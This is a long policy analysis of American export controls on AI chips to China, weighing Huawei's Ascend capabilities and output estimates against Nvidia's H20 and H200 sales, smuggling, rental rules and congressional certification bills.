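Ascend chips run on CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, the software that most AI developers use with Nvidia chips. Xu said in September 2025 that customers had raised many issues with Ascend since DeepSeek's rise, and promised to make most of CANN open source by the end of that year. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of Huawei's September 2026 conference, reports that just over 5,000 developers now contribute each month. Outsiders make up 61 percent of them, outnumbering Huawei's own staff for the first time. This suggests that, until recently, Huawei employees did most of the work of making other people's models run on its chips.

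McGuire writes that Ascend chips are substantially less reliable than Nvidia's and may not meet their stated performance, but he gives no failure rates. The design adds risk because it uses thousands of optical parts, any of which can fail. Xu acknowledged that existing optical cables were not reliable enough and said Huawei had made its optical links 100 times more reliable, which is also a company claim.

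Breakdowns and slow communication do the most harm in training, when tens of thousands of chips work on one calculation for weeks and a single fault can stop them all. Faults do less harm when chips are running a finished model, because another group of chips can take over a failed request. Chinese companies' choices reflect this difference. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported in September that leading Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek still train largely on Nvidia chips but use more domestic chips to run the models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models.

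Huawei trained its own 718-billion-parameter model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on Ascend chips, but it had a strong incentive to tolerate difficulties that a customer would not accept. China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* claims that in June 2026 a project involving Huawei completed post-training of DeepSeek V4 Pro on a CloudMatrix. Post-training adjusts an existing model and usually needs much less computing power than creating one. The source is also careless, crediting the CloudMatrix with 538 tokens a second at a limit of 50 milliseconds per token when Zuo and colleagues measured that speed at a limit of 15 milliseconds.

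Smuggling provides indirect evidence about the quality of Huawei's Ascend chips. In 2022 and 2023, Nvidia could legally sell China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites reporting that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling then, because the legal chips were good enough. The House Select Committee on China cites a report that DeepSeek was training on smuggled Nvidia chips by December 2025. If laboratories considered Ascends equal for training, they would have less reason to pay smugglers and take the legal risk. But part of the demand for smuggled chips comes from the shortage of Ascends, so smuggling does not reflect quality alone.

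### The published roadmaps

Huawei and Nvidia both announce chips years ahead. The total processing performance (TPP) figures for Huawei's chips are calculated from the speeds Xu announced, and most of the bandwidth figures come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

| Chip | Expected or actual release | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,000 | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 TB/s |
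| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 16,000 | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 32,000 | 14.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia Blackwell, in the NVL72 | 2025 | 40,000 | 8 TB/s |

The Ascend 950's TPP is about a third lower than the 910C's, but it supports 4-bit calculations at 2,000 TFLOPS, a third faster than the 910C's 8-bit speed. Its links to other chips are 2.5 times as fast as the 910C's, and the 950DT variant has a quarter more memory bandwidth. The 950DT may well be the better chip for running models despite its lower TPP.

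The Ascend 970, due in 2028, would still have a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the Blackwell chips in today's NVL72, but its memory bandwidth would be 80 percent higher if Huawei can get the memory.

Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, widens the gap. Xu claimed that Huawei's Atlas 950 system, with 8,192 chips, would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's first Rubin rack and 56.8 times as many processors, counting each Nvidia die as a separate processor. The rack holds 72 chips with two dies each, so Huawei would need 114 times as many chips to provide 6.7 times the computing power, and one Rubin chip would have as much computing power as 17 Ascend 950DTs. McGuire, comparing the best chips on both companies' roadmaps, also expected the gap to reach 17 times in the second half of 2027, up from five in 2025. NVIDIA (2026) announced in March that Rubin was in full production.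 For 2027 the company plans a rack of 144 Rubin Ultra chips, at least four times as fast as a Blackwell rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026).

Huawei now plans to release the Ascend 960DT sooner, but in smaller systems than it had announced. In September 2026 it moved the chip's release up to the first quarter of 2027. McGuire had predicted that Huawei would have no chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027, so if Huawei keeps to its new date, he was wrong by about nine months. In 2025 Xu promised a machine with 15,488 Ascend 960s and 30,000 PFLOPS on 8-bit numbers. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) describes one with 4,096 chips and 8,000 PFLOPS. The Atlas 950 that Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, not the planned 8,192, as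 董 (2026) noted in *华为全联接大会*. By September, Huawei said that Ascend 950 systems were in commercial use and that customers had installed more than 1,000 systems built with the 910C.

Some of Huawei's newest claims are not based on measurements. The company says large systems make training more efficient because the chips spend less time waiting for one another. According to one figure from its 2026 conference, a 100,000-chip cluster would run at 35 percent of its peak speed instead of 20 percent, a gain of 1.75 times. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) gives a gain of 2.75 times and attributes it to a simulation in a Huawei laboratory.

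### Good enough to run models, or for an army

The foreign availability claim doesn't require the CloudMatrix to beat the NVL72. By the standard of Part 768, the 910C would easily meet the control specification, since its TPP is two and a half times the threshold for the strictest part of the AI chip entry. In 2015, a Chinese etcher that merely met the 65-nanometer specification was enough to lift the control on every American etcher, and by the same reasoning the 910C would be a serious candidate for a foreign availability finding.

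They can also argue that the system is adequate for running models. Huawei's test system handled 96 requests at once on each of its 160 decode chips, so a single CloudMatrix could hold about 15,000 conversations at a time, each at some 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. An intelligence agency or a military headquarters could run a capable model for its entire staff on one machine, in a fixed building where supplying 550 kilowatts is practical. DeepSeek's order shows that a demanding buyer considers the newer chips adequate for this work.

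This argument is convincing for running existing models at a fixed site. Keeping Nvidia chips out of China will not stop the Chinese military from using a DeepSeek model. The argument is weaker for aircraft and ships, which have no room for 16 racks. Clusters had the same limitation in the 1990s.

The reply is that serving one user adequately does not mean a country has enough computing power. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would have the peak speed of about 440 NVL72 racks. Demand is also growing, because AI agents that work for hours use far more tokens than people asking questions. A military that wanted thousands of agents would compete with companies for the same chips. Training matters more to the argument, because the models that a Chinese headquarters would run on Ascends come from laboratories that still train mostly on Nvidia hardware. A control that slows those laboratories therefore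 also limits what the military can run, even if the military never needs an American chip itself.

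## Nvidia's H20 and H200: export decisions and the evidence behind them

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the American government stopped Nvidia's exports to China of the H20, a chip weakened for the Chinese market, then allowed them again, then opened the way for the much stronger H200. Supporters of the looser policy argued partly that Huawei was already supplying the chips that Nvidia could not. BIS controls AI chips on regional stability grounds, so Part 768 did not apply and nobody had to prove that claim before the policy changed.

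### The H20, blocked in April 2025 and allowed in July

Nvidia designed the H20 to meet US export limits by reducing its arithmetic speed while keeping its fast memory. According to McGuire, the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. The Trump administration blocked H20 exports in April 2025. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that the H20's memory bandwidth made it useful for running finished AI models for many users.

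In July the administration reversed its decision. The same month, the White House published an AI Action Plan that called for denying foreign adversaries advanced computing power. Weeks earlier, Kessler, the head of BIS, had told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year.

In August 2025, President Trump told reporters that the H20 was an old chip and that China already had an equivalent, or could combine two chips to match it. He had a fair case on quality. Huawei's 910C has about five times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). The H20 has about a quarter more memory bandwidth, which matters more for some parts of running a model, but two 910Cs beat one H20 on both measures.

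His case was weaker on quantity. If Kessler's figure was right, Huawei could not have replaced the H20 for Chinese companies, though it might have met the needs of China's armed forces. The later estimate of about 800,000 chips for 2025 would strengthen his case, but most of those chips probably contained Taiwanese dies and Korean memory that Huawei could no longer buy legally.

Another argument for selling did not depend on Huawei's output. It held that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them, which the House Select Committee on China describes as an effort to "lock in" American technology. This argument is consistent with the availability claim only if Chinese chips are good enough to draw developers away, because developers with no usable alternative would prefer Nvidia anyway.

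The Chinese government then kept the H20 out. McGuire called this "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, because Chinese companies were so short of computing power that any American chip would have helped them. The only other explanation he considered was that Beijing didn't understand how little its own industry could produce. He didn't consider that Beijing might be keeping a foreign competitor from taking Huawei's customers, which was the reported reason when it restricted H200 imports a year later.

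### "A few million" 910Cs

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, subject to a 25 percent export tax, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025). The next day Bloomberg reported that Huawei's progress had spurred the decision. It described the favorable view of the CloudMatrix 384 inside the White House and estimates that Huawei's production capacity for the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026. It relied on an unnamed person, so outsiders could not tell who had made the estimates or how.

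No published forecast of finished chips supports the number. Leaked Huawei plans put 2026 output at about 600,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI later estimated 430,000. McGuire's deliberately aggressive scenario reached one million. The figure makes more sense as an estimate of dies. Patel and colleagues' upper limit, which assumed no memory shortage, was more than five million, so an official who looked at SMIC's factories and ignored CXMT's memory factories could have arrived at a few million. Kessler also used the ambiguous phrase "production capacity" in his June testimony. His figure of 200,000 was for a different year, but a rise from that to a few million in one year needed an explanation.

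The estimate of Huawei's output mattered a great deal to the decision. Three million 910Cs would have a combined TPP of about 2.3 million H100s. By January 2026, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s. If the estimate was right, Huawei could have supplied about as much computing power as Chinese companies wanted from Nvidia, and withholding the H200 would have achieved much less. If the true figure was nearer half a million, H200 sales would provide computing power that Huawei could not.

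On December 12, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to dispute both Huawei claims. He cited the foreign parts in Huawei's chips and a November Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity so that Huawei's orders came first. He asked for a briefing by January 15, 2026, on "the evidence and analysis underlying the H200 decision."

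The rule implementing the decision took effect that same day. It is unclear whether Lutnick's staff gave Moolenaar the briefing. Six months later, Kessler told Congress that his department had supplied a confidential list of H200 license applications and their status, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Such a list records what companies asked to buy, but not why the administration thought Huawei could make millions of chips.

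### Nine certifications, none about Chinese supply

Under the January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, H200-class chips get case-by-case review only if the buyer is in China or Macau and the exporter makes nine certifications.

| Subject | What the exporter must certify or supply |
|---|---|
| The product | Units shipped in the United States so far, and the chip's speed, memory and power figures |
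| American supply | Sales to China will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from them |
| Volume | Total sales to China and Macau will not exceed half of American sales of the same chip, measured in TPP |
| Forbidden users | No military, intelligence or weapons user will get the chips or remote access to them |
| Customer checks | The buyer's procedures for screening remote users |
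| Remote users | A list of intended remote users with ties to China, Russia or six other places |
| Cloud services | The buyer will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users |
| Security | Physical protection at the buyer's site |
| Testing | An independent American laboratory will confirm the specifications of each shipment |

None of the certifications concerns what Huawei or any other Chinese company can make. BIS justified the rule by the national security benefits of American leadership in AI and did not mention foreign availability. It came closest in saying that the conditions should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Checking that would require an estimate of China's own output, but the certifications measure only American sales.

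BIS thus requires a laboratory to test the Nvidia chip but does not require anyone to test a Huawei chip for comparison, although it accepts laboratory comparisons as evidence of comparable quality under Part 768. It also issued the rule without asking for comments. In the 2014 etching case, the public had 15 days to submit facts about Chinese machines, but companies and researchers with good data on Ascend production had no equivalent opportunity in January 2026.

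The volume limit on H200 sales depends only on how many H200s American customers have bought since the chip's launch, so it doesn't respond to events in China. It would stay the same if CXMT solved its memory problems and Huawei's output tripled, or if Huawei's output collapsed.

The exporter's promise about American supply may be the hardest to keep. IFP found weak public evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock of H200s would deprive American customers, who had mostly moved on to newer chips. But making new H200s could reduce American supply, because the H200 uses the same memory stacks as Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, and suppliers had already sold all the memory they could make in 2026. IFP calculated that every 100,000 new H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, in which case American customers would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. That calculation assumes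 that memory output cannot grow in the short run. The rule sets no method for judging such cases, so BIS has to decide them using sales data from the exporter.

### A million chips allowed, twenty thousand delivered

IFP estimated from past American sales that the volume limit would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. One million would give Chinese companies about four times as much computing power as China could make for itself in 2026.

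The multiple of four depends on a low estimate of Chinese production. One million H200s equal about 260,000 B300-equivalents, which is about four times the bottom of IFP's published range for Huawei's 2026 output (62,000 to 160,000) and about 1.6 times the top. Under Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 H100-equivalents, the two are about equal. But much of Epoch AI's figure comes from chips with stockpiled or smuggled memory, and one million H200s would provide about eight times as much computing power as only the Ascends with Chinese HBM. The multiple therefore ranges from about one to eight, depending on which chips an analyst counts as Chinese, so the rule allowed the sale of at least about as much computing power as Huawei would add in a year.

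McGuire had assumed much larger exports of three million H200s in 2026, which the volume limit rules out. He calculated that China could not produce chips with that much total computing power in a year on its own until 2028 or 2029.

Actual sales were far smaller than either. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, then reportedly stopped while it waited for import approvals from Beijing and shifted capacity to its newer Rubin chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in mid-March that production would restart because the approvals had come. But Feith testified that no H200 had reached China as of April. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chip, reportedly including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received any. On July 14 Kessler described exports so far as "minimal", and Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s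 H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported that this covered both the mainland and Hong Kong.

The first substantial deliveries came that summer, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times story cited in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Together, these shipments were about 2 percent of what the rule could allow.

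By then, Chinese limits restricted purchases more than American ones did. The US government had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 chips each. To support domestic chipmakers, the Chinese government let in small batches and wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing also decides case by case.

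American and Chinese rules leave very few places for H200s. Under the January rule, a Chinese company that wants them for a data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, because the easier review applies only to buyers located in China or Macau. The Chinese government does not want the chips on the mainland. Hong Kong fits both rules because American export law treats it as part of China, but it has its own customs border with the mainland. Chinese regulators told companies that they could ship the chips there. However, Hong Kong cannot supply the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

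Feith offered several explanations for Beijing's resistance. Some officials may want to force Chinese laboratories to rely on Huawei. Others may be holding out for Blackwells, or may think that China already gets better chips through smuggling, remote access and overseas purchases. The August 2026 arrangement best fits the first explanation, because a government that only wanted a better offer would have little reason to let companies own American chips in Hong Kong but not in Shenzhen.

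Beijing's refusal of H200s suggests that China does not have enough chips, although some people read it as a sign that it does. If Chinese companies had enough, they wouldn't try to buy H200s and the government wouldn't need to stop them. The import restriction shows that officials value domestic chipmakers' sales above the extra computing power, but it is weak evidence of how much computing power China has.

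### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Licensed sales are a small part of the American computing power that Chinese companies use. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Feith, citing the estimate, put its median at about 660,000, or roughly a third of all the computing power in China. The range is wide, as expected when smugglers hide their records, but even the low end is more than ten times the number of H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August 2026.

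These figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. One million H200s would therefore have increased the country's stock by about half.

Court cases support the view that the trade is large. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a major server maker and one of Nvidia's largest customers, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Reuters reported that two universities close to the Chinese military had bought Super Micro servers.

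Some of the trade may have been legal. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system, in May 2025. That rule had absorbed earlier limits on sales to Chinese companies abroad, so Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could apparently buy Blackwells for about a year. BIS closed the gap with a statement on May 31, 2026. In July, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Kessler why the guidance let Chinese companies keep the Blackwells they already had. Kessler answered that companies without a license should disclose the violation themselves.

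Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in data centers in Malaysia, the Gulf or Virginia and use them over the internet. The chips never enter China, and for years export law dealt mainly with goods that crossed the border. Feith gave no estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent, and customs inspections can't detect rentals because nothing is shipped to China.

Under a BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit also applies to the combined total of linked data centers. It is equivalent to about 300 Blackwell chips, or just over four NVL72 racks, which is enough to serve a modest product but not to train a leading model. Data centers that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until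 mid-February 2027, to get a license. The requirement does not cover the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run, even if the owners are Chinese. This exemption could matter to ByteDance, whose business depends on recommendations. A data center operator may find it hard to show that a chip is recommending videos and not training a language model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also began to require licenses for AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers diversion likely. American companies' data centers there are exempt if the exporters report on them.

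Smuggled and rented Nvidia chips are American, so they can't support a foreign availability claim that depends on someone outside the United States making a comparable chip. They are relevant to controllability, which Goodman and colleagues studied for the computers of the 1990s. An exporter could fairly argue that if governments can't keep Nvidia's chips from Chinese buyers, refusing a license loses Nvidia a sale and denies China little.

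Two facts weaken that argument. Licensed H200s would add to the smuggled supply, and would replace it only if Chinese companies had all the chips they wanted. AI servers are also more like the old Cray supercomputers than like the office computers that Mosbacher released from export controls in 1989. They are expensive, only a few companies make them, and large numbers need a building with a great deal of power. Controls on them are weakest along the chain of sellers. Nvidia sells to server makers, who sell to data centers and cloud companies, and Huang has said that Nvidia often doesn't know the final user. The November rule will help show whether BIS can control that chain.

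### Whether China has "all the chips they need"

In May 2026, after a trip to Beijing with Trump, Huang made the strongest version of the availability claim. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* reports an interview in which he said China "obviously has all the chips they need" and "that's the reason why they don't need ours". He also said Huawei had had a record year and was flourishing in Nvidia's absence.

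Huang then made a different claim, that China had more than ample technology for its national security needs. He may well be right about military needs, which are the standard in Part 768. As a description of the whole country, his statement was wrong, and Nvidia's own orders were part of the evidence against it. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s a few months earlier but were not receiving them because Beijing had not let the chips in. Nvidia's low sales in China therefore reflected a government decision more than a lack of need.

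According to Feith, executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said in public that a lack of advanced chips is the main thing holding their companies back. McGuire notes that DeepSeek repeated the point in its December 2025 technical paper for the V3.2 model. Engineers have some reason to blame hardware for a weak result in such a paper, but they also have reason not to embarrass a government that promotes Chinese chips.

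American companies were short of chips too, so a shortage alone does not prove that China is worse off. Microsoft said in January 2026 that customer demand for its cloud chips exceeded supply, and Huang predicted that Nvidia would be unable to meet demand through 2027. The Chinese companies differed in the kind of chip they were short of. Nvidia's recorded sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers elsewhere moved on to Blackwells. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were ordering two million H200s at about $27,000 each. They would hardly have ordered about $54 billion worth of a 2024 chip if they could buy enough of something comparable at home. Some of the orders may have been speculative, from buyers who expected to receive only a fraction, but even a quarter of them would exceed Epoch AI's estimate of 910C production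 for 2026.

Later events also weakened Huang's argument. In September Huawei admitted that its supply could not keep up with demand and its prices rose. In November, when BIS restricted rentals, Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays. Losing access to data centers in Malaysia would have been only an inconvenience if Chinese factories had been making all the chips the country needed.

Huang's claim would be easier to defend if he meant something closer to "all the chips they need to stay competitive", because Chinese laboratories continue to release strong models and efficient software partly makes up for scarce hardware. But those laboratories used Nvidia chips that they had bought, rented or smuggled as well as Ascends, so their success is not evidence that Chinese chips are sufficient.

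### The hearing of December 3, 2026

Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, shortly after Nvidia's board reinstated him as chief executive. Much of the three-hour hearing dealt with smuggling and his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and that senators suspect of diverting them to China. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman (Decoding Fox News, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

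The admission changes how Huang's statement in May bears on the availability claim, because if Chinese companies were well supplied, part of that supply was Nvidia's own. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying when he said earlier that there was no evidence of smuggling.

At the hearing, Huang defended sales to China on different grounds, arguing that American companies should be free to compete abroad with older generations of their technology if the government permits it (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called the position "totally unacceptable".

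The H200 is older than Nvidia's newest chips, but a foreign availability claim should compare it with what the buyer can get elsewhere. The H200 is still ahead of those alternatives, with almost a third more TPP than Huawei's 910C and nearly twice as much as the Ascend 950. Huawei expects to pass it in 2027 with the Ascend 960. Until then, an American company selling H200s in China would be offering the best chip legally on the market. If Huawei keeps to its schedule and secures enough memory, Huang's argument will become considerably stronger within a year or so, at least on quality.

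Huang told the committee that Nvidia had developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips, but conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it. Widespread use would make the chips easier to control and produce better data on smuggling, which is the weakest part of any estimate of China's computing power.

### Bills that would make Commerce certify

The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would write limits on the most capable chips into law and, in Feith's summary, require the Commerce Department to notify Congress and certify to it before approving sensitive licenses. It would also speed up exports to allies. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the act into the Senate's annual defense bill in July 2026. Warren said at the hearing that Huang had lobbied successfully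 against similar provisions the year before.

On the day of the hearing, Scott gave the last approval the sponsors needed to attach three export-control bills to the final defense package. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban would not cover the H200, which BIS could still license case by case, presumably after notifying Congress.

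Beijing criticized US chip curbs when three export measures entered the defense bill in July, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Feith treats such complaints as a sign that the controls hurt China. But the complaints are weak evidence about AI chips in particular, because related bills also target chipmaking machines, which China still imports in large quantities.

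The certification would shift the burden of proof to Commerce from the exporter, who bears it under Part 768. Before a sale goes ahead, Commerce would have to make a formal statement, which members of Congress could challenge. An official who believed that Huawei was about to make a few million chips could say so on the record, and Moolenaar would not have to ask by letter.

Whether that produces evidence on Chinese production depends on what Commerce has to certify. An exporter can satisfy all nine certifications in the January rule without knowing anything about Huawei. A certification that a sale will not harm national security would let Commerce assume any level of Chinese output. One that named the Chinese alternative, the number of units and the source of the estimate could be checked against teardowns and later production figures.

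Lutnick, who received Moolenaar's request a year ago, will appear before the Banking Committee on December 17, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Senators may therefore get some answers sooner.

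## Huawei's gains in China and abroad: whether controls create the rival supplier

Jensen Huang also argues that export controls are building up Huawei, the competitor that will make them useless. He said in 2026 that American policy had "already largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that he has repeatedly complained that the policy forces Nvidia to hand Huawei a $50 billion Chinese market (*英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%*, 2026).

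The argument that controls create a rival supplier has four premises. Controls keep Nvidia out of a market, Huawei gains Nvidia's customers and their money, Huawei spends the money on better chips, and it then makes enough of them to supply China and other countries. At that point, American controls no longer keep chips from anyone. Cray made a similar argument about India's PARAM supercomputer in 1993.

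### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In a 2026 podcast he said the share had "dropped to zero". Both figures are his own, and independent estimates of Nvidia's recent share are all above zero.

Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 66 percent in 2024 and about 40 percent in 2025, when Huawei's share was about the same. Kok and colleagues reported that Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimated Nvidia's 2025 share at 55 percent. TrendForce estimated that Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers together held 34 percent in 2025, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026).

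The newest count, from the research firm IDC, covers January to June 2026. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in those six months, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000.

| Estimate | Period | Nvidia | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | 2024 | 66% | Not given |
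| Bernstein | 2025 | About 40% | Huawei about 40% |
| Hutong Research | 2025 | 55% | Not given |
| TrendForce | 2025 | 34%, with other foreign firms | 66% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 34% | Huawei 28% |
| TrendForce forecast | 2026 | 21%, with other foreign firms | 79% |
| Bernstein forecast | 2026 | About 8% | Huawei about 50% |

All these firms agree that Nvidia is losing market share, but their estimates of its remaining share vary widely, possibly because some count chips and others count revenue or servers.

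IDC's figure is also hard to reconcile with what Nvidia could legally sell. Nvidia told investors that licensed H200 shipments brought in less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the quarter that ended on July 26, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), a Chinese business commentary. Data center revenue that quarter was $89 billion, so at about $27,000 each, Nvidia sold at most 33,000 H200s. Most of IDC's 678,000 chips must have been something else, such as weaker models or smuggled ones. IDC did not say which products it counted or whether they included Blackwells.

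The comparison with Huawei depends heavily on the mix of Nvidia chips. Assuming all of Huawei's chips were 910Cs, Nvidia's had about a quarter of the computing power of Huawei's if they were all H20s, and about four times the computing power of Huawei's if they were all Blackwells.

Huawei's Eric Xu told journalists in the autumn of 2026 that Nvidia's share was hard to measure, but that Ascend had probably overtaken it, based on the data Huawei could collect. The published record of the briefing gives no share and no method. IDC's count shows Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year, though Huawei may have passed it since then, and Huawei's data may leave out smuggled chips. Chinese suppliers together may have led earlier, since Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put them above half of the market in July.

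### A bigger share of too few chips

Market share leaves out unmet demand, so Huawei's share can rise even as Chinese companies get fewer chips. Suppose those companies want 100 chips, and Nvidia sells them 90 and Huawei 10. If Nvidia leaves and Huawei doubles its sales to 20, Huawei's share rises from 10 percent to 100 percent, while Chinese companies are 80 chips short.

According to IDC, Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more. If the missing chips were H20s and Huawei's additional chips were 910Cs, Huawei more than replaced the lost arithmetic speed but replaced only about 40 percent of the lost memory bandwidth. Smaller Chinese companies filled part of the gap. Alibaba's T-Head had 7 percent of the market, Cambricon 5 percent, Kunlunxin 4 percent and Hygon 3 percent. Iluvatar CoreX reportedly doubled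 its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips this year, and gave ByteDance some chips that Iluvatar had meant to use itself.

Huawei's executives say Ascend chips are in short supply. In the same briefing in which he claimed the lead, Xu said Ascend was still far from meeting demand in China and urged suppliers to make more chips faster. Another executive, Yu Chengdong, said on September 29 that China's advanced chip factories could not keep up with fast-growing demand, and that Ascend had to share them with Huawei's phones. A seller gains a little from calling its product scarce, but the executives were also admitting that Huawei cannot supply all the customers who want to switch from Nvidia.

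In August, Liang (2026) found in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank, told Kok and colleagues in November that SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

Revenue shows the same gap between winning customers and serving them. Huawei earned about $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and expects about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. Morgan Stanley estimated that all Chinese suppliers together would sell about $21 billion of AI chips this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. If Huang is right that the market is worth $50 billion, Chinese companies are filling less than half of it. Some of Huawei's growth also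 comes from higher prices. The Ascend 950PR cost about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year and more than 80,000 by September, so a customer with a fixed budget now gets about a quarter fewer chips.

### Washington's controls and Beijing's instructions

At first, Nvidia kept selling in China despite American controls. The first rules, in October 2022, blocked its best chips, and Nvidia replaced them with slightly weakened versions. Over the next year it reported more than $9 billion in sales to China, according to CSIS, though some of that came from chips that few people used for AI. Two years after the controls began, Nvidia still had two-thirds of the Chinese market by Bernstein's estimate.

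Nvidia's steep fall in China came after the Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, but the Chinese government also contributed to the fall. In September 2025 Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips, and the next day Huawei, long secretive about its chip business, announced its chip plans for years ahead, as Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025) reported. After Trump allowed H200 sales, Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 of the chips to enter from Hong Kong, and Nvidia has since confirmed that it stopped shipping the H200 to China.

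Those 600,000 chips would have had about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output. Beijing therefore did more than Washington that year to protect Huawei from competition with the H200, and ending the American controls on that chip would not have restored Nvidia's sales.

Huang's supporters can reply that Beijing turned away from Nvidia because Washington had made it an unreliable supplier. The Trump administration reversed its ban on the H20 within three months. Data center builders plan years ahead, and Huxiu (虎嗅网) points out that a single export license gives them little assurance about later supplies. This reply is plausible, but if it is right, uncertainty is as much to blame as the controls themselves, and a looser policy that changed every few months would create the same uncertainty.

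Defenders of the controls usually answer that China wanted its own chips long before 2022. Feith told senators that Chinese firms came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles, drones and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. Patel and colleagues recall that China shut out Google in the 2010s, partly to foster its own internet companies, and expect it to seek the same independence in AI hardware. These examples show that Chinese industries can succeed without controls to spur them, but controls could still affect how fast an industry grows.

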